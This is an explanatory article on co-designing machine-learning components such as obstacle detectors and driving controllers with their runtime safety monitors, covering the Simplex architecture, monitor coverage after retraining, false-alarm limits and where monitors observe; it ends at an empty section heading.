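# Co-design of machine-learning components and their safety monitors

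## Learned components, safety monitors and what developing them together means

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as the software that finds obstacles in a car's camera images. A safety monitor checks the learned component during operation and triggers a safe reaction when it detects danger. Engineers usually add the monitor after training the component. Co-design means developing the two together, so that the component is easier to monitor and the monitor covers the properties that nobody can demonstrate for the component. This work is part of safety engineering and usually concerns cars, drones, aircraft and robots, whose failures can injure people.

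### One cycle, from camera image to braking

Suppose a car has an obstacle detector, a neural network that looks for obstacles in images from a camera. The camera delivers many images a second, and for each one the detector must output "brake" or "carry on" before a deadline, because the car keeps moving while the network computes. Meanwhile, the monitor runs its own check. If either the detector or the monitor outputs "brake", the car brakes. The action taken when the monitor intervenes is called the fallback. In this car the fallback is emergency braking; in other systems it may be a handover to a simpler controller or to a human driver.

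Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied a car almost exactly like this one. Their monitor is a second neural network that checks whether the current image resembles the images used to train the obstacle detector. An image that doesn't is called an out-of-distribution input. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose categories do not include dogs. Any label the network gives the dog will be wrong. Fog, a faulty sensor or an overturned truck can also make an image unlike the training data. But the images this kind of monitor is meant to detect only partly overlap with those the network gets wrong, because an unfamiliar image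 is not necessarily dangerous and a network can miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street.

The monitor can also work without the camera. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car that a single neural network drives from start to destination. Their monitor uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and triggers emergency braking if, for instance, the car comes within the minimum safe distance of an obstacle ahead without slowing down.

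Each cycle can end in one of four ways. The component acts safely and the monitor stays quiet. The component would have caused a crash and the monitor prevents it. The component would have caused a crash and the monitor fails to prevent it, either because it detects nothing or because it brakes too late. Or the component would have acted safely and the monitor intervenes anyway, which is a false alarm. From counts of these outcomes Terrosi and colleagues compute monitor coverage:

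coverage = crashes the monitor prevents ÷ crashes the component would cause without it

Suppose the obstacle detector alone would let the car crash 20 times in a million simulated kilometres, and the monitor prevents 18 of those crashes. The monitor's coverage is 90 per cent, and two crashes remain. Coverage means little unless false alarms are reported too. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) includes the extreme case of a monitor that gives a warning on every input, which makes the monitored network safe but its performance bad. In traffic, false alarms are also dangerous, since braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.

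Before such a car goes on sale, its maker needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The braking car's argument might start from the claim that the car does not hit obstacles at speeds up to 50 km/h on public roads, and divide it into claims about the detector, the monitor and the brakes. Engineers have long experience with claims about brakes, but the claim about the detector is the difficult one to support.

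### Why engineers put a simple part around a complex one

Nobody has a complete specification of an obstacle to check the detector against. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary definition, "person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs, and "person" is defined in terms of "human", which needs its own definition, and so on without end. In practice, the training images serve as much of the specification, and no collection of images is complete.

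Methods for mathematically verifying neural networks are orders of magnitude behind current perception models, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), since researchers benchmark even the best methods on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues give the same assessment of the large networks in today's autonomous vehicles in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). That leaves testing, but if a self-driving car must crash no more often than a human driver, Terrosi and colleagues consider a simple statistical demonstration by road testing infeasible because of the amount of testing required.

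Before neural networks were common, control engineers addressed a version of this problem with the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex, unverified one when a monitor detects danger. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify, and they run the two in separate virtual machines. A small verified object lets the fast program rearrange the list but never add, delete or alter an item. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the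 sorting, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. This works because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than proving that a program always sorts correctly.

A steering or braking command has no such test of correctness. Sha instead checks the weaker condition that the simple controller can still keep the system stable from the state that follows the command. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new controller for normal flight. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in states that the secondary controller can handle.

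*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines that region exactly. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible ones. If the simple controller takes over in a recoverable state, every later state is guaranteed to be recoverable too. A common switching rule shrinks the recoverable set by a margin and hands control to the simple controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. The margin is computed from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of one time step.

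At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the braking car slows by 7 metres per second every second and needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 13.8 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 1.4 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore brake for a stationary obstacle when the gap falls to about 15.2 metres, plus an allowance for the time the brakes take to respond. This calculation does not depend on the neural network, so the car stops however bad the network is, provided that the distance measurement and the brakes work.

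The design changes what engineers have to prove. According to Sha, they must still verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it does its job under all the faults considered. The switching rule needs equal care, because switching too late is unsafe and switching too early wastes the complex controller's ability. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the limiting factor as how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback controller recovers.

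Simplex also suits learned components because developers change these components often. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally used to test new controllers safely and to update controllers while a system runs.

Perception is a harder case than control, though. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple controller that needs no learned perception is often hard to design, so the usual fallbacks are to alert a human driver or to brake. But a human may react too slowly, and stopping abruptly on a motorway is itself dangerous. A monitor without learned perception is similarly hard to design, since a plain laser measurement cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stops for every object is of little use.

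Perception Simplex, a forerunner of the system by Bansal and colleagues, shows what a checkable monitor can achieve. It detects obstacles in lidar data with a classical algorithm, and its designers proved that the algorithm finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Obstacles farther away must be taller for detection to be guaranteed, and this determines the maximum speed at which the car can provably stop in time. But the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the only fallback is a full stop. The car may also drive much too cautiously even when its neural networks make no mistake.

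Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ask of each design that pairs a learned component with a monitor whether there is a region of operation that is both safe and effective, and that engineers can describe in terms easier to assure than the learned component itself. For a given detector, there may be no such region. The monitor's designers can then do little on their own, and the remaining option is to change the detector.

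### The usual sequence and five ways to depart from it

Teams usually train the component, freeze it and then add a monitor, for practical reasons. System integrators buy many learned components from other firms, as *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) notes, and may have no way to retrain them. Ferreira and colleagues add that a separate safety team can build an external monitor later, and that people with different training are less likely to overlook the same problems.

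The drawback of developing the monitor separately is that its designers have to accept the component's weaknesses, and may even misjudge what they are. Two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so a monitor that has learned what a "normal" image looks like may pass images that the detector gets wrong and reject images that it handles well.

Joint development takes five forms:

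1. Engineers choose the settings of both parts together. Training stays separate, but image sizes, network designs and alarm thresholds come out of a single search. In the car of Yuhas and Easwaran the obstacle detector and the monitor share one processor, so a slower and more accurate monitor takes computing time away from the detector.

2. Engineers train the component to be monitorable. Monitorability is how easily a monitor of a given kind can detect the component's errors. A close relative is learning with rejection, in which one network learns both to classify an input and to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues see possible gains in performance from such training, but also a drawback: any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model.

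3. The monitor's signal enters the component's training. The simplest version is to store the images that set off the monitor, have people label them and add them to the training data. A controller that learns by trial and error can instead receive a penalty each time the monitor has to step in.

4. The proofs about the two parts depend on each other. Engineers prove that the component behaves safely under a stated assumption, for instance that visibility exceeds 100 metres, and the monitor checks during the drive that the assumption holds. Bloomfield and colleagues describe monitors in general as a way to shift part of the work of certification from design to operation.

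5. The two parts exchange data in operation. In the classical Simplex architecture supervision runs one way. In the design by Bansal and colleagues the safety layer can send the violated constraint back to the learned layer and request a new action before it overrides, and it can also use the learned layer's lane detection, which safety standards ordinarily forbid.

A project can combine several of these ways of developing them together, but they differ in how separate they keep the component and its monitor. Yuhas and Easwaran's risk calculation assumes that the two networks make their mistakes independently as long as neither misses its deadline, and they justify this by training the monitor on its own. Anyone who trains the two networks together loses that justification and has to measure how often both fail on the same image.

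### Support in both directions

Engineers can design a component so that its monitor is easier to assure. Suppose they train the obstacle detector so that nearly all its remaining misses happen in poor light. A light sensor with a fixed threshold could then do much of the monitoring, and it would be far easier to assure than a second neural network. Delseny and colleagues, writing for the aerospace, rail and car industries, list two related problems as open: how to build models "robust by design", so that the surrounding system has fewer failures to handle, and how to give a component an index of confidence in its own functioning.

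The monitor can also reduce what the safety case must show about the component. If the target is at most one crash in ten million kilometres and the monitor's coverage is 90 per cent, the detector on its own may cause up to one crash in a million kilometres. Confirming this looser figure takes roughly a tenth of the test driving needed to confirm the target directly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers a ready-made argument of this general kind for learned components, with a monitor around the whole vehicle or around a single sensor. The saving depends on the coverage figure, however, which applies to one particular detector and can change when the detector does. A monitor that is itself a neural network also has the difficulties of machine learning. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for every learned component, but warn that novelty detection is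 never perfect, because a network learns only the features its training task required.

Research on these questions is scattered under different terms, so a search for "co-design" finds only part of it. Yuhas and Easwaran use the word in their title, but Bansal and colleagues write about "cooperative runtime assurance", and machine-learning researchers about "selective classification" or "learning with rejection". The monitor also has many names, including safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag and emergency layer. The term "coverage" can be especially misleading, because in selective classification it means the share of inputs on which a classifier answers instead of abstaining. "Acceptance rate" is a clearer term for this. A classifier that never abstains has 100 per cent coverage in this sense, even though its built-in monitor prevents no accidents.

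## Why retraining the component changes how well the monitor works

The saving in test driving that a monitor promises comes from a short calculation:

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

A hazard here is a situation in which the component would cause a crash if the car had no monitor. Engineers count the hazards by testing the component alone, measure the monitor's coverage in simulation, and multiply the two. Coverage depends on which hazards the component creates, so after retraining the component, engineers have to measure coverage again as well as recount the hazards. Terrosi and colleagues call the solution of only recounting the hazards "illusory", because it treats coverage as a fixed property of the monitor.

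### A change in the mix of hazards

Suppose the component creates 100 hazards over a certain distance. Eighty are easy for the monitor, such as a stationary lorry straight ahead, and it catches 95 per cent of them. The other twenty are hard, such as a cyclist who appears from behind a parked van, and it catches 10 per cent. The monitor misses 4 easy hazards and 18 hard ones, so 22 end in accidents and its coverage is 78 per cent.

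After retraining, the component handles most easy situations by itself. Over the same distance, it now creates 10 easy hazards and 25 hard ones. Hazards have fallen by 65 per cent, but accidents have risen to 23 (0.5 from easy hazards and 22.5 from hard ones), and coverage has fallen to 34 per cent. An engineer who kept using the old coverage figure would have predicted 35 × 0.22 = 7.7 accidents, about a third of the true number.

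The monitor is unchanged and catches the same share of each kind of hazard as before. Removing 70 easy hazards prevented only 3.5 accidents, because the monitor caught nearly all of those hazards anyway, while five additional hard hazards caused 4.5 more accidents. At these catch rates, one hard hazard causes as many accidents as 18 easy ones.

Coverage can fall even when the car becomes safer. If retraining had left the hard hazards at 20, coverage would still have dropped to 38 per cent, but accidents would have fallen to 18.5. It therefore helps to report the accidents that the monitor prevents separately from those that remain. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) calls these two measures Safety Gain and Residual Hazard, and adds an Availability Cost for the performance that the monitor takes away. In the example, the monitor prevents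 78 accidents before retraining and 12 afterwards, while the accidents that remain rise from 22 to 23.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the general case for conventional programs. Their "asymmetric" systems consist of a primary program and a checker that looks for errors in its output. They showed that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of the program and its checker, because both can fail on the same inputs. Engineers already knew that two separately written versions of a program often have this problem, but they trusted checkers more readily because a checker is usually simpler than the program and does something different.

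For each situation x, let θ(x) be the probability that the component fails and C(x) the probability that the monitor catches the failure. Averaged over the situations that occur in operation, the probability of an accident is

P(accident) = mean θ × (1 − mean C) − covariance of θ and C

The covariance is positive if the component tends to fail where the monitor is strong, and negative if it tends to fail where the monitor is weak. If the car met 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard situations, the mean of C is 52.5 per cent both before and after retraining.

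| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Component fails in easy situations | 8% | 1% |
| Component fails in hard situations | 2% | 2.5% |
| Accidents according to the product of the means | 47.5 | 16.6 |
| Correction for the covariance | −25.5 | +6.4 |
| Actual accidents | 22 | 23 |

An engineer who tested the monitor on each kind of situation and averaged the results would have been far too pessimistic about the old component and too optimistic about the new one. Popov and Strigini point out that the product does not even give a safe upper limit, because nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance.

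Engineers could instead record the catch rate for each kind of hazard and recalculate with the new counts. This is better, but it assumes that the catch rate within each kind stays the same. That rate can change because the monitor examines the component's output as well as its input, and two versions of the component can fail differently on the same input. For example, one version may make a car brake too late for a lorry while another makes it swerve towards the lorry, and a monitor may catch only one of these failures.

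According to Popov and Strigini, a new version of a component is certain to improve the whole system only if it succeeds on some inputs where the old version failed and fails on none where the old version succeeded. Even an ordinary bug fix can violate this condition if it removes an error the checker always caught and introduces one the checker misses. Retraining changes weights throughout a neural network, so developers have much less reason to expect the new version to succeed everywhere the old one did.

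In some cases coverage does carry over. Popov and Strigini distinguish partial checkers, whose specification allows them to miss some errors, from complete ones, which must catch every error and raise no false alarms. Sha's sorting check is complete, so its coverage is 100 per cent for any sorting program, provided the check has no bugs. Coverage also carries over when faults become more frequent but their mix stays the same. Engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use, measure what share of the resulting faults the checker catches, and apply that figure to normal operation, because the physics gives them reason to expect the same mix. A lidar monitor in traffic is a partial checker, and there is no comparable reason to expect training to reduce all hazards in the same proportion.

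### Five versions of one driving controller

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs with a real neural network. They trained a driving controller by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. They used the same lidar monitor with all five versions. The monitor is a conventional program that estimates the relative speed of objects ahead from two successive scans.

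Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each starting point had a route through 15 other places. The lowest level of traffic, h0, has 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level h1 doubles the pedestrians, h2 doubles the vehicles and h3 doubles both.

Measuring coverage in such a simulation takes care because, if the monitor is active from the start, an early false alarm slows the car, which may then never meet the hazard that would have caused the crash. Terrosi and colleagues therefore first ran every trip without the monitor, until the car arrived or crashed, and recorded the controller's commands. They then replayed the same trip with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They counted a crash as prevented if the car avoided the collision, and counted any alarm before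 those two seconds as false.

C2 and C5 were the two best controllers when driving alone:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone (C2 → C5) | Coverage (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km, with monitor (C2 → C5) | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| h1 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| h2 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
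| h3 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

Without the monitor, the later controller crashed 26 per cent less often than the earlier one at h2, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often. Averaged over the four levels, the car with C5 and the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Assuming that the coverage measured with C2 still applied gives a prediction of 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

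Terrosi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Each version made 600 trips per traffic level and could crash only once per trip, so by a rough calculation the increase at h0 could easily be due to chance and the one at h2 is borderline. Coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points at every level, which is too much to be due to chance.

Training made the monitored car safer overall. At h0, C1 crashed 0.95 times per kilometre alone and 0.228 times with the monitor, both much higher than the rates for C5. The monitor also reduced crashes for every version of the controller. From C1 to C2, the controller's own crashes almost halved while coverage stayed at 76 per cent, so the simple calculation would have given the right answer for that step. But an engineer could not have told from the controller's own crash rate which training steps were harmless.

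It is unclear how far the result applies to real cars. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.5 kilometres at h0, and a mature controller's rare failures may be quite different in kind. All five versions come from a single training run, so the experiment can't show how often training lowers coverage. Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect exists, and suggest repeating the experiment with several training runs and more mature controllers. They also didn't report which kinds of crash remained at each stage, so they didn't separately observe the shift towards hard hazards that they use to explain the lower coverage.

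The replay method also left out the accidents that false alarms can cause, and including them could make the effect worse. A better controller may learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely, and a monitor that interrupts them with emergency braking can cause an accident.

An earlier round of the experiment had different results. In slides for a workshop in February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues reported that the monitor prevented 75, 82, 75, 77 and 74 per cent of crashes at the five stages, so coverage hardly changed. Precision, the share of alarms that were justified, fell from 63 per cent at the first stage to 14 at the second and 10 at the last. The false-alarm rate per simulation step was the same at the first two stages. Precision fell because the car drove longer between crashes, which left more time for false alarms for each real one. Any monitor with a constant false-alarm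 rate loses precision in this way when its component improves, even if its coverage does not fall.

Nobody appears to have published a replication by December 2026. The closest recent work changes the vehicle instead of the controller. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) put a shield around a learned controller for a simple simulated vehicle. A shield is a monitor that replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Theirs requires the distance to every obstacle to exceed the braking distance, mv²/2F, where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. Because the shield checks every command, its guarantee holds for any controller, including a retrained one. But the guarantee depends on m and F. If the mass grows by 20 per cent and the braking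 force stays the same, the vehicle needs 20 per cent more distance to stop, and a shield that uses the old mass acts too late. In the simulations, an outdated shield allowed collisions. Such a shield is close to a complete checker only while its model of the vehicle is correct and it has the obstacles' positions.

### Evidence that better training helps the monitor

Research on novelty detectors for image classifiers seems to support the opposite conclusion. These monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, and many use the classifier's own outputs or internal features. Researchers usually measure their quality by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen novel image a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing, and 100 per cent is perfect separation.

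Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They tested two detectors after every tenth pass through the training data. The simpler detector flags an image when the network's highest class probability is low. Its AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy, from 81 per cent for a network with 86 per cent test accuracy to 87 per cent for one with 95 per cent. But the detectors missed more novel images when the networks were most accurate. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, which makes a network too confident about images it has never seen, and partly to an overlap between their familiar and novel images.

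Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and the detection of unknown categories on the standard small benchmarks. Across networks of very different designs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories that resemble the known ones and 0.63 for those that don't. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was almost perfect. They explain the correlation by calibration. A well-calibrated classifier that is 70 per cent confident is right 70 per cent of the time. The usual training objective rewards calibration, so a classifier with fewer errors should have more meaningful confidence values, and its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown category. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because good calibration on images from the known categories doesn't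 guarantee meaningful confidence values on images from unknown ones.

The rule did not hold consistently in later tests. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), a follow-up to the work of Henriksson and colleagues, covers four networks, three detectors and three sets of novel images. The trend reappeared for ordinary photographs, but it was unclear for pictures of house numbers and absent for random noise. One detector separated noise from photographs with an AUROC of 99.8 per cent on one network and 5.5 per cent on another, where it scored the noise as more familiar than the photographs. Networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point had AUROC values up to 10 per cent apart on the photographs and up to 20 per cent apart on the house numbers. Poorly chosen detector settings can't fully explain this variation,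 because the results also varied for the simplest detector, which has no settings.

The most thorough comparison is by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested 21 detectors on each of 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images and differed only in how their developers had trained them. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76 per cent, the accuracy of the standard version, and declined slightly beyond that. Some modern training methods, such as blending two images into one, raise accuracy but compress the network's internal features, so that the features of familiar and novel images overlap more. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in the results, far more than the choice of either alone. These results also explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, which had varied the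 architecture as well or had looked at a narrower range of accuracies.

### Monitors outside and inside the component

In Popov and Strigini's formula, retraining the controller changes θ, the pattern of its failures, but leaves C, the lidar monitor's abilities, largely unchanged. Retraining can't improve the lidar, only change how often the car needs it and for what. If the monitor is a detector that uses the classifier's own features, retraining the classifier changes C as well. It can make novel images easier to detect by separating the known categories more cleanly, or harder to detect by compressing the features.

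The classifier studies also test each detector on the same novel images whichever network it monitors, so their results can't reflect a shift in the mix of hazards, which is what changed in the driving experiment. The studies also don't count accidents or the component's errors in operation. Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM, a detector based on statistics of the network's internal features, was among the best at recognising novel images. But at telling the network's correct answers from its wrong ones on familiar images, it scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing, while the simple confidence detector scored 85 per cent. If most of a car's hazards come from mistakes on ordinary streets, a high AUROC for novelty is weak evidence of good coverage.

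So the two lines of research don't contradict each other, and neither predicts what will happen to a detector that reads the component's features in a moving car. Repeating the paired runs of Terrosi and colleagues with both kinds of monitor on the same series of controllers could show what happens, but none of these studies did that.

Retraining the component can raise or lower an external monitor's coverage, depending on which hazards the training removes. Lidar supplies its own light, so a lidar monitor can easily catch most of a camera network's failures in the dark. Adding night-time images to the network's training data would remove hazards that the monitor already catches, which would lower its coverage. Adding images of low or thin obstacles that the lidar tends to miss would raise it. A team that chooses training data by the component's error rate alone has no reason to prefer the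 obstacle images, even where they would prevent more accidents.

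## Setting one requirement for the pair and choosing what the monitor observes

Engineers can also use the accident formula in reverse, starting from the accident rate they are willing to accept. Suppose the component alone creates 10⁻⁴ hazards an hour, or one every 10,000 hours, and the limit for the whole car is 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour. The monitor may then miss at most one hazard in a thousand:

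required coverage = 1 − (accident limit ÷ hazard rate) = 1 − (10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴) = 99.9%

This is a requirement for the pair, because a team can meet it by improving either part.

| Hazards per hour, component alone | Coverage needed for 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour | Coverage needed for 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | none | 99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | none | 90% |

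According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a car must stay below 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour to match the average human driver in Germany. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) cites a far stricter target for transport aircraft of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour.

If the component produces a tenth as many hazards, the monitor may miss ten times as large a share of them. If nobody can build a monitor with more than 90 per cent coverage, the component must produce no more than 10⁻⁶ hazards an hour. This trade-off is valid only if engineers measure coverage again after changing the component.

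Coverage also depends on how often the fallback works. Some models in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore include a separate probability that the emergency stopping manoeuvre succeeds. If a monitor detects 99.95 per cent of hazards in time and braking then avoids the crash in 99.95 per cent of those cases, coverage is just over 99.9 per cent.

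By a common statistical rule, a monitor that misses none of n hazards has, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below 3/n. Demonstrating 99.9 per cent coverage therefore requires about 3,000 hazards without a miss. At 10⁻⁴ hazards an hour, that takes 30 million hours of driving. If the component produces a tenth as many hazards per hour, the monitor needs only 99 per cent coverage, which requires 300 hazards to demonstrate, but these also take 30 million hours to occur. Splitting the requirement between component and monitor therefore reduces testing only if engineers can produce realistic hazards, in simulation or on a test track, faster than they occur on the road.

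### False alarms and single images

The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, and safety sets part of it. If the monitor raises f false alarms an hour and each causes a collision with probability q, then

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage) + f × q

If the monitor raises one false alarm per thousand hours and one in 10,000 false alarms causes a collision, the false alarms alone use up the limit of 10⁻⁷. If only one in 100,000 causes a collision, they use a tenth of the limit, and the required coverage rises to 99.91 per cent.

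Hourly limits are much stricter than the per-image figures common in research. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a limit of one false alarm per thousand hours allows only one in 36 million images. Ferreira and colleagues list several standard measures, including the share of bad inputs a detector finds when it accepts 95 per cent of the good ones. At that setting, it would reject 1,800 good images an hour. Successive images look alike, so many of these rejections would come in clusters. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the car brakes, but the car then reacts later.

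Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through this translation for an aircraft. A neural network detects no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, partly because the pilots also watch for the signs, so the limit is a lenient 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai assumes two signs on an average four-hour flight and so halves this figure, leaving 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component.

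The component has twelve images in which to find a sign, and reports it if enough of them, say six, contain a detection. If the network's misses were independent, it could miss the sign in 12 per cent of images and still meet the limit. But a trained network always gives the same response to the same image, as Pai stresses, and twelve successive images of one sign are nearly the same. If the network found or missed each sign in all twelve images, it could miss the sign in only 0.02 per cent of images. The permissible error rate per image therefore depends heavily on how errors cluster, which a test on unrelated images cannot measure.

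### What the monitor should detect

Engineers can give the monitor one of four tasks:

- It can detect operation outside the intended conditions, for instance at night if the maker has approved the system only for daylight. Engineers call the approved conditions the operational design domain.
- It can detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input.
- It can detect a wrong output of the component.
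- It can detect that the whole system is about to violate a safety requirement.

Much of the research on monitors concerns detecting unfamiliar input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is only a substitute for the real task of detecting wrong outputs. It defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which the network is correct. A perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside that scope. Two networks trained on the same images usually have different scopes and so need different monitors, whereas a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would be the same for both.

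Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. One of the paper's networks classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, 80.4 per cent after a moderate increase in brightness and 55.2 per cent after a larger one. If a monitor rejects all the moderately brightened photographs as unfamiliar, it discards about four correct answers for every error. If it accepts all the ordinary photographs as familiar, it lets through the 6.3 per cent that the network gets wrong.

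To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that always tells them apart from familiar ones. In most cases where the unfamiliar images showed new categories of object, this perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

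The result could be much worse in operation, because new categories are rarer on the road than in such tests. Suppose a test has 10,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 6.3 per cent wrong, and 10,000 images of new categories, all of which it gets wrong. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94 per cent. If only one image in a hundred shows a new category, 10,000 images produce 100 errors on new categories and about 620 on familiar images, so the same detector catches 14 per cent of the errors.

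A wrong output is not always dangerous, however. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck and keeps a safe distance from it. The monitor in that work predicts violations of system safety instead. In one case study, an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline while taxiing. The monitor takes the component's recent outputs, the recent deviations and conditions such as cloud cover, and forecasts a probability distribution for

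safety metric = |distance from centreline| − 5 m

A value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor bases its warning on the pessimistic end of the distribution. Most monitors instead indicate only whether a constraint is violated and give no failure probability, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out. But the forecaster is a neural network too, and it needs a reliable measurement of the aircraft's actual position.

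### Four observation points

The monitor's task limits where it can get its information. According to Valentin and colleagues, the European aviation regulator EASA asks for monitoring of a learned component's input, output and internal representation of the situation. A monitor could also use a separate sensor. The comparison below draws mainly on the survey by Ferreira and colleagues.

| Observation point | Information | Computing cost | Independence |
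|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Poor light, blur and sensor faults, but little about this component's own weaknesses | Low for image statistics, higher for a second network | High, apart from the shared sensor |
| Internal layers | How the component has processed the input | Often high, because there are many values to check | Low |
| Outputs | Low confidence, implausible or inconsistent results | Very low for confidence, high if the network must run several times | Low |
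| Separate sensors | Objects and distances the component got wrong | Processing for an extra sensor | Highest |

Checks on the output can be simple. For example, if an object detector finds a pedestrian in one image, misses her in the next and finds her again in the third, it has probably made a mistake. A separate sensor such as lidar is good at checking geometry, but it cannot read a speed limit sign.

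*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a network that inspects photographs of rear-axle welds at a Renault factory, and a simple input monitor that checks each photograph for brightness and blur. A French testing laboratory tried the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor detected 90 to 100 per cent of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but 21 to 32 per cent of its alarms were false. The laboratory counted an alarm as correct if the image was badly degraded, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld, so the test measured how well the monitor detected unfamiliar input.

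Valentin and colleagues monitored the internal values of a network that finds the corners of a runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They broke these values down into 512 recurring patterns, some of which correspond to runway edges or markings and others to the visual style of a particular simulator or satellite service. A simple statistical model used just 34 of the patterns to predict whether the network had found what it needed to locate the corners, with an AUROC of 96 per cent. But in the images the model was supposed to reject, all four corners lay outside the frame. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, and detecting such an error is much harder than detecting that the runway is missing.

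### The case for and against independence

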